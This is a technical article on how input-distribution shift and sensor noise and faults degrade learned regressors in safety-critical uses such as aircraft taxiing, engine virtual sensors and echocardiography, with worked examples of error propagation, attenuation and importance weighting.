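# Input-distribution shift and sensor noise in safety-critical learned regressors

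## What a learned regressor is and what its test error leaves out

A learned regressor is a model that predicts a number from an input, using a function $f$ fitted to examples. Each example pairs an input $x$, such as an image or a series of sensor readings, with a target $y$, the correct output. Training adjusts the parameters of $f$ until its outputs $f(x)$ are close to the targets. Developers then run the model on examples they kept out of training and report the average error, which is usually their first evidence that the model works. When a wrong output can injure someone, this evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because a low average can include a few large errors and partly because the model receives only what its sensors record.

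Boeing's experimental taxiing system, TaxiNet, contains a neural network (a function with many adjustable parameters arranged in layers) that takes an image from a camera on the aircraft's right wing. The network outputs the cross-track error (the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and that line). A controller converts both numbers into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement for the whole system is that the aircraft must stay within 1.5 m of the centreline (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*).

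A virtual sensor is software that estimates a quantity from the readings of other sensors. *Virtual Sensor Modelling using Neural Networks* (2017) explains that diesel engine makers want such software because a physical sensor adds cost and may not fit. In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to estimate how much fuel enters an engine from the readings of two noisy sensors. The true values for training such a model often come from an instrument that the finished product cannot carry. *CNN-based Compressor Mass Flow Estimator in Industrial Aircraft Vapor Cycle System* (2024), which concerns an aircraft cooling system, describes a flowmeter that is highly accurate in the laboratory but does not tolerate the vibration of flight. As a result, nothing on board independently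 measures the same quantity once the virtual sensor is in service.

The third example comes from medicine. In *Deep learning interpretation of echocardiograms*, Ghorbani, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a network on ultrasound images from 2,850 patients to estimate, among other things, the volume of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. Here too, a deployed model's performance is difficult or impossible to assess, because clinical images arrive without true values, as Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging*.

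### Error measures and nominal error

For $n$ test examples, the two commonest measures are the mean absolute error and the mean squared error:

$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|f(x_i)-y_i|,\qquad \mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2.$$

The root mean squared error is the square root of the mean squared error and has the same unit as the target. Both it and the mean absolute error need a baseline for comparison. Ghorbani and colleagues' network predicted the volume of the ventricle at its emptiest with a mean absolute error of 13.3 mL, compared with 25.4 mL from assigning every patient the average volume. For the ventricle at its fullest, the errors were 20.5 mL and 35.4 mL.

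Nominal error is the average error, by whichever measure, on held-out data from the same source as the training data, with working sensors. In mathematical terms it estimates an expectation over one probability distribution, $p_{\text{train}}(x,y)$, which describes how often each combination of input and target occurs in that source. The quantity of interest is the expectation over the distribution in use:

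$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{use}}}\bigl[(y-f(x))^2\bigr].$$

Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, state that the average error over training examples is an unbiased estimate of the error in use only when the training and deployment distributions are the same. The same holds for the average over held-out examples from the training source. Even without a shift, test error can understate a model's true error, because developers who consult the same test set through many rounds of revision let information about it leak into their choices. Castro and colleagues raise this problem as a concern for regulators.

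Average test error weights each condition by its frequency in the test set. Suppose fog covers one test image in a thousand, and a position regressor is wrong by 0.3 m on average in clear air and by 5 m in fog. Its mean absolute error is 0.305 m. Making it as accurate in fog as in clear air would reduce the mean error by only about half a centimetre. But the original regressor would have a mean error of 1.24 m at an airport with fog in a fifth of its images. Rarer conditions may be missing from the test set entirely. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 10,000 cases, a test set of 1,000 independent cases has roughly a 90% chance of containing none.

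Measured error varies across the range in the same way. Wong and colleagues found a mean relative error (absolute error divided by the true quantity) of 6.61% over all fuel quantities, 15.96% for the smallest fifth of the range and 2.53% for the largest fifth. Some of that gap comes from dividing by small numbers. Larger quantities typically matter more in this engine, and the overall mean overstates their relative error. For a requirement on small injections, it would understate the error by a factor of more than two.

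An average error also doesn't determine how often large errors occur. Suppose one regressor is always 0.5 m wrong, and another is exact in 95 cases out of 100 and 10 m wrong in the other five. Both have a mean absolute error of 0.5 m. Their mean squared errors differ, at 0.25 m² and 5 m², but a regressor that is always 2.2 m wrong would also score about 5 m². Reporting both measures helps somewhat. *ViViEchoformer* describes a regressor for ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the left ventricle expels with each beat, and reports a mean absolute error of 6.14% and a root mean squared error of 8.4%. The ratio between them is 1.37, compared with about 1.25 for normally distributed errors centred on zero, so large errors are probably more common here than in a normal distribution with the same mean absolute error. The two figures aren't enough to calculate how common errors of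 any particular size are. Later models have lower average errors (EFNet reached 3.7 percentage points on a standard public set of heart videos, according to *China-calibration-ready echocardiographic feature modeling for LVEF-derived dysfunction classification*), but those averages don't determine how often large errors occur either.

Nominal error measures a regressor's error only on the distribution its test data came from. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) used a simulator with five kinds of weather and four times of day, but trained their taxiing network only on images of clear weather at noon. Test error on such images doesn't measure the network's error in the other nineteen combinations. Boeing's system tracked the centreline well in the late morning but consistently failed to track it in the early morning, and the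 only difference was the time of day.

### What sets regression apart from classification

Much of the research on unreliable models concerns classification, in which the output is one of a fixed list of categories. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, formally distinguish regression by its target, which can take any value on a continuous scale. The practical differences between regression and classification follow from this distinction.

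A regression error has a size and a sign. Asaadi and colleagues' network outputs negative numbers for positions left of the centreline and positive numbers for positions to the right. If the aircraft is 0.5 m to the right and the network outputs −0.5 m, the error is only a metre, but a controller acting on that output will steer the aircraft further to the right. Both standard measures discard the sign, so errors that alternate between left and right can get the same score as errors that are always to one side.

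A regressor's wrong estimates also tend to be plausible. Among Ghorbani and colleagues' patients, the volume of the full ventricle averaged about 94 mL, with a standard deviation of about 47 mL. An estimate that is off by 40 mL, twice the mean error, will often still be an ordinary volume for a human heart, so a check for impossible values will not catch it.

Classifiers usually produce a score for every category, and a low top score can serve as a crude warning. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list this top score among the methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs. A network trained to output a single number has no such score, and for that reason Gustafsson and colleagues consider this common design insufficient for safety-critical use. Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to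 Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, also note that most methods for adapting a model to new conditions without its original training data work by sharpening the class scores, and therefore apply only to classification. Dividing the output range into bins gives a regression problem rough categories. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) divides the safe range of sideways offset into five bins and that of heading into three, which simplifies the analysis but discards differences within a bin.

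Whether an error does harm depends on a limit in physical units. Asaadi and colleagues distinguish errors, which are any discrepancy between output and true value, from failures, which may occur when an error passes a specified bound. An error larger than the limit set by the safety requirement is an exceedance, and the mean error does not measure how often exceedances occur. In some applications the limit applies to the quantity itself, so the harm also depends on where the true value lies relative to the limit. If the diagnostic threshold is an ejection fraction of 50%, an estimate four points too low changes the result for a patient whose true value is 52% but not for one at 65%.

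### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and targets in training and in use, $p_{\text{train}}(x,y)\neq p_{\text{use}}(x,y)$. One can write a joint distribution as a product in two ways,

$$p(x,y)=p(y\mid x)\,p(x)=p(x\mid y)\,p(y),$$

and the main kinds of shift correspond to changes in different factors.

In covariate shift the inputs have a new distribution while the relation of target to input stays the same:

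$$p_{\text{train}}(x)\neq p_{\text{use}}(x),\qquad p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)=p_{\text{use}}(y\mid x).$$

An engine that runs mostly at low load on the test bench and then at high load in service is an example of input-distribution shift, provided that its sensors and physics are unchanged. Castro and colleagues consider this the fortunate case, because a predictor that is correct in one setting remains correct in the other. However, they add that the training data must cover the inputs that occur in use, and that performance is not guaranteed on kinds of variation missing from those data.

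In concept shift, the relation between input and target changes, so $p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)\neq p_{\text{use}}(y\mid x)$. If an injector nozzle wears so that more fuel passes for the same sensor readings, the old function gives the wrong quantity however well it fitted the old data. The relation also changes when people define the target differently, as when two hospitals follow different conventions for labelling the same image. Hodge and colleagues' definition also requires $p(x)$ to stay fixed, but in practice $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ may change together.

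Target shift, which the classification literature calls label shift, reverses the roles of input and target:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y)\neq p_{\text{use}}(y),\qquad p_{\text{train}}(x\mid y)=p_{\text{use}}(x\mid y).$$

*ReTaSA* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an organ-failure score. Large hospitals receive the sickest patients, so high scores are more common there than in small clinics, but patients with a given score have the same symptoms in both places.

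Target shift can bias even a good regressor. Suppose heart volumes average 120 mL in the hospital that supplied the training data and 80 mL in a screening clinic, with a standard deviation of 20 mL in each. Suppose also that an image yields a size reading equal to the true volume plus random error, which also has a standard deviation of 20 mL. If the volumes and errors are normally distributed, the best estimate lies halfway between the reading and the local average. For a reading of 100 mL, the best estimate is therefore 110 mL in the hospital and 90 mL in the clinic. At every reading, the hospital's regressor overestimates the volumes of the clinic's patients by 20 mL on average, because target shift has changed $p(y\mid x)$ even though the scanner and anatomy are the same.

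Correcting for a shift in the target distribution is harder in regression than in classification. With $k$ classes, a developer needs to estimate only $k$ weights, one for the change in each class's frequency, but a continuous target requires estimating a whole function, $p_{\text{use}}(y)/p_{\text{train}}(y)$. Kim and colleagues show that the equation for this function is ill-posed, meaning that small errors in the data can produce large errors in the solution.

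### When the sensor changes

All these definitions treat $x$ as given. In an engineered system, $x$ is the input that the sensors record and pass to the model, which is distinct from the physical state $z$ that they measure. Eastwood and colleagues write $x=m_E(z)$ (using $L$ instead of $z$), where the mapping $m$ depends on the environment $E$, including the camera and the lighting. They call a change in the measuring system a measurement shift. Castro and colleagues make the same distinction for medical images. A change in the patients alters $p(z)$, while a change of scanner or protocol alters $p(x\mid z)$, which they call acquisition shift.

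Some sources count sensor faults as covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues do, and their examples include blurred camera images and a confusion of Celsius with Fahrenheit. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) likewise names differences between scanners as a common cause of covariate shift, though it also describes acquisition shift as a change in the mapping from anatomy to image. This classification is partly justified for images. A blurred image of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, and if the target is a contour that a radiologist draws on the image itself, the new image can still determine the new contour.

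For a regressor whose target is a physical quantity, it often fails. If the target depends on the recorded input only through the physical state, then

$$p(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid z)\,p(z\mid x)\,dz,\qquad p(z\mid x)\propto p(x\mid z)\,p(z).$$

A new sensor characteristic changes $p(x\mid z)$, which in general changes $p(z\mid x)$ and therefore $p(y\mid x)$, even though the physical relation $p(y\mid z)$ is unchanged. In the simplest case, a sensor starts to read too high by a constant $b$. Then $p_{\text{use}}(y\mid x)=p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x-b)$, so the correct output for a reading of $x$ is now the one that used to be correct for $x-b$. The temperature example works the same way, since a recorded 30 is a hot day in Celsius but below freezing in Fahrenheit.

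Covariate shift and sensor offsets have different remedies. The standard correction for covariate shift gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs, which assumes that their targets are still right. After a sensor offset, those targets are wrong for the readings, so reweighting reinforces the error. The remedy is instead to undo the change in measurement, either by recalibration or by a method like the one Eastwood and colleagues propose, which adjusts the early part of a network until its features have their former distribution again.

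An error can therefore arise at several points in the chain from physical state to sensor, recorded input, model, prediction and action. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes an aircraft taxiing system in which the physical state includes the aircraft's position, the runway and the light. A wing-mounted camera records frames of 360 by 200 pixels, a network of about 100 layers estimates offset and heading from each frame, and a conventional controller turns the estimates into steering commands. These commands move the aircraft, so each estimate affects the position from which the camera records the next frame. Nominal error measures only the step from recorded input to prediction, under one input distribution and with a working camera.

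## How sensor noise and sensor faults turn into prediction error

How much an error in a recorded input changes a learned regressor's output depends on how steeply the output varies with that input. If the output rises by 5 units for each unit of a reading, a reading that is 0.1 units too high makes the output 0.5 units too high. The same calculation extends to many inputs and to random errors.

### Noise passing through a trained model

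Let $x_0$ be the input that perfect sensors would record and $x=x_0+\varepsilon$ the input that the real sensors record. Suppose the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero and has covariance matrix $S$. This matrix has the noise variance of each channel on its diagonal. Its other entries are covariances, which measure how far the noise on two channels rises and falls together. For small noise, a Taylor expansion of the model around $x_0$ gives

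$$f(x_0+\varepsilon)\approx f(x_0)+g^\top\varepsilon+\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon.$$

The gradient $g$ lists the slope of the output with respect to each input, and the Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how the model curves. Since $f(x_0)$ is fixed and $g^\top\varepsilon$ averages zero, the output variance to first order is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]\approx\mathbb{E}[g^\top\varepsilon\varepsilon^\top g]=g^\top S g.$$

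Its square root is the spread (standard deviation) of the output. The quadratic term does not average zero, so it shifts the mean output:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)]-f(x_0)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(HS),$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A sensor with no bias can therefore produce a biased output wherever the model curves. For $f(x)=x^2$ and a noise spread of 0.5, the output is on average 0.25 too high at every $x_0$.

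The variance formula is standard in measurement science, where JCGM (2023), the international committee for measurement guides, calls it the law of propagation of uncertainty. It is easy to apply to a neural network because the software that trains the network can also calculate $g$. *Neural networks in pulsed dipolar spectroscopy* (2021) applies it to a network that converts a spectroscopic signal into a distribution of molecular distances. Another method carries the covariance through the network one layer at a time. *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (2019) points out that a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a constant turns $S$ into exactly $WSW^\top$, whatever the distribution of the noise. Only the non-linear steps between such layers require approximation.

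Both formulas fail when the noise is large enough to move the input to places where the gradient or curvature differs. For $f(x)=x^2$ at $x_0=0$, the gradient is zero, so the variance formula gives an output standard deviation of zero, but normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 produces an output standard deviation of 0.35.

The leaky ReLU, a common non-linear step in neural networks, consists of two straight lines that meet at a kink. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) explains that the linear approximation to a network of such units is exact as long as the noise doesn't push any unit across its kink. When the noise does push a unit across, the Hessian doesn't reveal the error, because it is zero on every straight piece. For example, if $f(x)=\max(0,x)$, $x_0$ is just below zero and the noise is normal with a spread of 1,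 both formulas give zero, but the outputs average 0.40 and have a spread of 0.58.

The usual alternative is Monte Carlo sampling, in which a developer makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on them and calculates the mean and spread of the outputs. This method doesn't assume that the noise is small, but it takes many runs. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) used 75,000 draws per case to check a formula intended to replace sampling.

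### Models that subtract one sensor from another

Suppose two sensors, $a$ and $b$, measure the same quantity $q$, and heat from a nearby engine adds $u$ to the reading of $a$ and $1.25u$ to that of $b$. The model $f=5a-4b$ then gives exactly $q$, because the two heat errors cancel. If the sensors are otherwise precise, training will favour these weights.

If each channel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the gradient $(5,-4)$ gives an output variance of $25\times0.01+16\times0.01=0.41$. The output standard deviation is therefore 0.64, more than six times that of the noise on either sensor. If both channels have the same noise, the output variance is $(5-4)^2\times0.01=0.01$ and the standard deviation is 0.1. An offset of 0.3 on channel $a$ alone gives an error of 1.5.

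The plain average $(a+b)/2$ has a spread of 0.07 from the independent noise and 0.1 from the common noise, and the offset causes an error of 0.15. It handles heat poorly, with an error of $1.125u$. On test data with precise sensors and no heat, the two models have the same nominal error.

A model that relies on the difference between two sensors for the same quantity needs both to be right, so the second sensor doesn't provide redundancy. Developers can check for this reliance by looking for large weights of opposite sign in the gradient. They can also calculate $g^\top Sg$ separately for independent and common noise, since using the covariance matrix for the wrong type of noise would make the spread wrong by a factor of six here.

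### What each sensor fault does

A sensor fault adds a structured error $d$ to the reading, and for a small fault the output error is about $g^\top d$. The effect also depends on whether the model reads one instant or a window of recent readings. Two simple window models show the range of possible effects. One averages the last ten readings. The other estimates a rate of change by subtracting the oldest reading from the latest and dividing by the time between them. A learned window model may do both.

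A sensor offset of $b$ gives a one-instant model with slope $g$ an error of $gb$ at every instant. The ten-reading average is wrong by $b$, but the rate estimate is unaffected because the subtraction cancels the offset. Drift is an offset that grows. At 0.01 units per hour, it is too small to notice within a ten-second window, but after a week the one-instant reading and the average are both wrong by 1.68 units. The rate estimate is wrong by only the drift rate of 0.01 units per hour.

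A gain error multiplies every reading by the wrong factor. If a sensor reads 5% low, a true 1 becomes 0.95 and a true 20 becomes 19. The error is therefore largest at the extremes, and a calibration check at zero won't reveal it. Averages and rates are also 5% low. If only one channel of $5a-4b$ has the gain error, the two terms no longer cancel as they should, and the model's error grows with the measured quantity.

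A spike is a single wrong reading. It causes only one wrong output, possibly a very wrong one, in a model that uses only current readings. A spike of size $d$ shifts the ten-reading average by $d/10$ for ten successive outputs. The rate estimate shows a false jump when the spike enters the window and an equal jump in the opposite direction when it leaves.

A stuck sensor keeps reporting an old value. The error of a one-instant model starts at zero and grows as the true quantity moves away, even though every reading is normal. The average settles at the stuck value within ten readings, and the rate estimate falls to zero, which would be correct if the quantity were steady. A flat window also lacks the usual noise, so it may be an out-of-distribution input for a trained network, in which case the training data did little to determine the output.

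The effect of a missing reading depends on what the software puts in its place. Inserting a zero creates a spike as large as the true reading, and repeating the last value creates a stuck reading. Interpolation is usually more accurate, but it has to wait for the next valid reading, which adds a delay. Some software deletes the missing entries and joins the remaining readings together. A window of ten readings then covers more time than it did in training, and a model trained on the usual spacing will overestimate rates of change.

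A delay of $\tau$ seconds gives a one-instant model an error of about $g$ times the input's rate of change times $\tau$. For an aircraft moving sideways at 0.5 m/s, a delay of 0.2 s makes the estimated position wrong by 0.1 m, but the error disappears when the aircraft stops moving sideways. If every channel is equally late, a window model gives the right answer for a slightly earlier moment. A delay on only one channel can do more harm. For example, a model might estimate flow speed from the time a ripple takes to travel between two sensors a metre apart. At 2 m/s the ripple takes 0.5 s, but if the downstream channel is 0.1 s late, the apparent time is 0.6 s and the estimate drops to 1.67 m/s, even in steady flow.

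### Why averaging removes only independent noise

Averaging $n$ readings with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ reduces the variance to $\sigma^2/n$, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. With a spread of 0.1, the average of 100 readings has a spread of 0.01. An offset has the same sign in every reading, so nothing cancels. With an offset $b$, the mean squared error of the average is

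$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

and $b^2$ remains however large $n$ becomes. If $b$ is 0.3, the 100-reading average is still wrong by about 0.3, and a controller that uses it receives the same error at every step.

Averaging only partly removes noise that persists from one reading to the next. If each of $n$ readings has noise variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have a noise correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is $\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)\rho]/n$, which approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ as $n$ grows. With $\rho=0.2$ and a standard deviation of 0.1 per reading, averaging cannot reduce the standard deviation below about 0.045. The same formula applies to several sensors read at the same instant, so ten sensors on one faulty power supply may be little better than one.

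The error also depends on whether the sensor readings or the model's outputs are averaged. With $f(x)=x^2$ and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the average of many outputs settles at 0.25 above the correct value, because every output has the same curvature bias. Averaging $n$ readings before applying $f$ divides both the noise variance and the curvature bias by $n$, as long as the physical state doesn't change while the readings are taken.

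### Noise in the training data flattens the fitted relation

So far the model has been fixed. If the sensors were also noisy when developers collected the training data, the noise changes the model that they fit. Suppose $y=\beta x_0$, with $x_0$ centred on zero, and the training data contain the noisy reading $x=x_0+\varepsilon$. Least squares gives the slope $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)/\mathrm{Var}(x)$. Independent noise adds nothing to the covariance but increases the variance of the readings, so with enough data the fitted slope is

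$$\hat\beta=\lambda\beta,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x_0)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_0)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

This flattening is called attenuation, and $\lambda$ is the attenuation factor or reliability ratio. This factor does not depend on the number of training examples. Independent noise in the targets makes the fitted slope less precise but does not flatten it.

In the simplest case, the target is the true value itself, $y=x_0$. Suppose the signal has a standard deviation of 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The fitted slope is then $4/(4+1)=0.8$, so a true value of 5 gives a prediction of 4 on average, and −5 gives −4. The prediction is $0.8(x_0+\varepsilon)$, so its error is $-0.2x_0+0.8\varepsilon$ and its mean squared error is $0.04\times4+0.64\times1=0.80$. The correct slope of 1 would have a mean squared error of 1.00 on the same readings. The flatter slope has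 a lower mean squared error because it shrinks readings that are extreme partly by chance.

The discount is right for only one noise level. If the noise spread doubles to 2 in use, the mean squared error of the 0.8 model rises to $0.16+0.64\times4=2.72$, whereas refitting at the new noise level would give a slope of 0.5 and a mean squared error of 2.00. The slope is also wrong if the sensor improves. With no noise, the 0.8 model still has a mean squared error of 0.16, while the correct slope of 1 would give zero error.

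| Noise spread in use | Slope 1 (fitted without noise) | Slope 0.8 (fitted at spread 1) | Slope 0.5 (fitted at spread 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.72 | 2.00 |

*Mean squared error for $y=x_0$ with a signal spread of 2.*

A change in noise level therefore changes $p(y\mid x)$, just as an offset does, even if the sensor remains unbiased. The factor also depends on how much the signal itself varies, so a model fitted to a population where the signal varies widely discounts readings too little in one where it varies little.

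### Noisy inputs in neural networks and trees

*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2025) shows that noise in the inputs alone can make a model predict high values too low and low values too high, even with perfect labels and evenly spread training data. Astronomers have long seen this pattern when estimating the properties of stars from their light, and many blame poor labels or too few extreme examples. For a relation that depends on the $n$th power of the input, Ting derived an approximate flattening factor of $1/(1+n^2\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_{x_0}^2)$, where $\sigma_\varepsilon$ and $\sigma_{x_0}$ are the spreads of the noise and the signal. When the signal spread is ten times the noise spread, the factor is 0.99 for a straight line, 0.96 for a square and 0.92 for a cube. In his simulations, the flattening was even stronger when the noise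 exceeded the signal.

More inputs help if they carry the same signal with independent noise. In simulated spectra with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, Ting found a factor of 0.63 with ten informative wavelengths and 0.85 with a hundred. When the stars' temperatures also varied, the signals at different wavelengths no longer rose and fell together, and much of this benefit disappeared.

A flexible network does not prevent this flattening. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, Ting (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 1,000 noisy examples of $y=2x_0$. He measured flattening as the slope of predictions against true values. The slope was about 0.9 when the signal spread was three times the noise, 0.5 when they were equal and 0.1 when the signal was 0.3 times the noise, as the linear formula predicts. Varying the strength of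 weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made no difference.

*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related effect in networks that receive an image and a second variable that also influences the target. When the second variable was noisy, part of its influence remained in the network's response to the image. The resulting bias levelled off as the training set grew, so more data did not remove it.

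Tree models divide the input range into regions and predict a constant in each. *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (McCoy, Wooten and Peterson, 2026) tested BART, which sums many small trees, on a function that jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. With input noise, a reading of −0.2 may come from a true value on either side of the jump, so ordinary BART predicted a value near 0 there. The noise turned the sharp step into a ramp, just as it flattens a slope.

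### Correcting for noisy inputs

The main corrections treat each true input as an unknown to estimate along with the model. Ting's version for neural networks, LatentNN, gives every training example $i$ an adjustable input $\hat x_i$ and minimises

$$\sum_i\frac{(y_i-f(\hat x_i))^2}{\sigma_y^2}+\sum_i\frac{(x_i-\hat x_i)^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\sigma_y$ is the spread of the errors in the targets. The first sum rewards inputs that fit the relation, and the second keeps them close to the recorded readings. With equal signal and noise spreads, this raised the slope of predictions against true values from 0.5 to about 1 for a single input, but only from 0.2 to 0.7 for three correlated inputs. On simulated spectra the slope was at least 0.95 with ten or thirty wavelengths. With three wavelengths and the strongest noise it reached only 0.5. All these tests used simulated data with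 known noise. The method needs both $\sigma_\varepsilon$ and $\sigma_y$ in advance, and underestimating $\sigma_\varepsilon$ leaves some of the flattening in place.

McCoy and colleagues built a similar correction into BART and called the result meBART. In their one-dimensional simulations, meBART estimated all four true functions more closely than BART did. On noisy test readings, its mean squared error was about the same as BART's and sometimes varied more. They explain this with the reading of −0.2, for which meBART predicts nearly −1 and BART predicts 0. If the true output is 1, the squared error is about 4 for meBART and about 1 for BART. On two medical datasets, the differences between the methods were smaller than the standard errors. meBART assumes that the noise averages zero and has a known variance, so it doesn't correct for an offset.

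A corrected model can therefore be worse on average than the flattened one when its inputs in use are as noisy as those in training. In Ting's single-input test with equal spreads, a slope of exactly 2 has twice the mean squared error of the flattened slope of 1 on equally noisy readings. But the flattened model can still be worse at extreme values. For $y=x_0$ with a noise spread of 1, the model with slope 0.8 has a mean squared error of $0.04x_0^2+0.64$ at a true value of $x_0$, and the corrected model has 1 everywhere. The flattened model is better for true values between −3 and 3 and worse outside that range, where about 13% of cases fall if the signal is normally distributed. If the safety requirement concerns large deviations, such as an aircraft far from the centreline, those cases may matter most.

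A developer who knows the true relation and the current noise level can also adjust for a changed sensor without retraining. Regression calibration, an older method that McCoy and colleagues describe, replaces each reading with the average true value for that reading. With the signal spread of 2, that average is 0.8 times the reading at a noise spread of 1 and 0.5 times at a spread of 2. Changing this factor to match the current noise gives the refitted model's error of 2.00 in the example. For a curved model the method is only approximate, because the average of $f(x_0)$ isn't $f$ at the average $x_0$.

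Ting also suggests reversing the regression, by fitting a model that predicts the readings from the quantity of interest and then searching for the value that best explains a new reading. This puts the sensor noise in the model's output, where it doesn't flatten the fitted relation. The method works best when the training labels are more accurate than the readings.

### Adding noise during training

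Developers often add random noise to the training inputs on purpose, to make a network less sensitive to small disturbances. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed what this does to the fitted model. If the added noise is independent on each input and has a small variance $\eta^2$, training with it is equivalent to training on the original inputs and minimising

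$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x)-y)^2\bigr]+\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i\Bigl(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The second term is a smoothness penalty (a form of Tikhonov regularisation) because it increases the loss where slopes are steep. It is also the output variance $g^\top Sg$ averaged over the training inputs, with $S=\eta^2I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Bishop's Taylor expansion of the network's output also produces a term that multiplies the remaining error by the curvature. This term vanishes to the order of the approximation because the best-fitting function passes through the average target at each input.

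For a straight line, the penalty and attenuation are the same. If clean readings of $y=x_0$ have a signal spread of 2, adding noise with a spread of 1 gives a slope of 0.8, which is the best slope for sensors that have that much noise in use. Adding noise therefore helps when the training data are cleaner than the data in use and developers know by how much. If the training readings are already that noisy, adding the same amount again lowers the slope further, to $4/6\approx0.67$. In this linear case, resampling the noise during training makes attenuation worse, although Ting argues that it leaves attenuation unchanged.

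The penalty also discourages a model from relying on differences between sensors. The sum of squared slopes is 41 for $5a-4b$ and 0.5 for $(a+b)/2$. Training with independent noise therefore moves the model towards the average, which does not cancel the effect of heat.

Bishop's result holds for small noise, a large dataset and a network flexible enough to represent the best-fitting function. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) derives the same penalty by assuming that the model fits its training points almost exactly, and notes that the penalty makes the function flat near those points. The penalty does not control the slope far from them, where a faulty sensor may put the input. In *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995), Bishop recommended regularisation rather than training with noise for most practical applications.

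Independent, zero-mean noise also represents most sensor faults poorly. It reduces the slopes without removing them, so an offset still shifts the prediction in proportion to the remaining slope. Even the plain average, which the penalty favours, is wrong by 0.15 for as long as sensor $a$ reads 0.3 too high.

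## How a changed input distribution turns into prediction error

A learned regressor's average error can rise even when every sensor works perfectly, because the average depends on which inputs the model receives. Let $e(x)$ be the expected error at input $x$, averaged over all the targets that can occur with it. The error in use is this quantity averaged over the inputs in use:

$$R_{\text{use}}=\int e(x)\,p_{\text{use}}(x)\,dx.$$

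Nominal error estimates the same integral with $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ in place of $p_{\text{use}}(x)$. For squared error,

$$e(x)=\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)+\bigl(f(x)-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]\bigr)^2.$$

The variance is the scatter in the target that no model could predict from that input, and the squared difference is the error the model adds. If more of the images are foggy, and fog hides information needed to determine the aircraft's position, the average error rises even for the best possible regressor.

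The error in use can differ from nominal error for three reasons. Conditions from the training data may occur in new proportions, which changes $p(x)$ but not $e(x)$. Conditions absent from the training data may occur, and nobody has measured $e(x)$ for them. The relation between input and target may also change, which changes $e(x)$. A sensor offset changes this relation, and reweighting the old data cannot correct for it.

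### Known conditions in new proportions

Suppose a position regressor has a mean error of 0.2 m in daylight and 1.5 m at dusk, and daylight makes up 95% of the test images. Its average test error is $0.95\times0.2+0.05\times1.5=0.265$ m. If the model is used at dusk half the time, its average error is $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times1.5=0.85$ m, more than three times as large, even though its mean error in each condition is the same as before.

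A developer can calculate the new average from the old test data by importance weighting. Each test example gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)},$$

which is $0.5/0.95\approx0.526$ for a daylight image and $0.5/0.05=10$ for one at dusk. The weighted average of the errors estimates the error in use, but it is less precise than the number of images suggests, because a few images carry much of the weight. The effective sample size measures this loss:

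$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With 1,000 test images, 950 in daylight and 50 at dusk, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 5,263, so $n_{\text{eff}}\approx190$. If errors have the same variance in both conditions, the estimate is about as precise as one from 190 equally weighted images, and the 50 dusk images account for 95% of its variance. Adding 450 daylight images would raise $n_{\text{eff}}$ only to 193, whereas adding 450 dusk images would raise it to about 1,310.

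Developers can apply the same weights to training examples or to prediction intervals. With continuous inputs, they usually have to estimate the weights, and one large, badly estimated weight can dominate the result.

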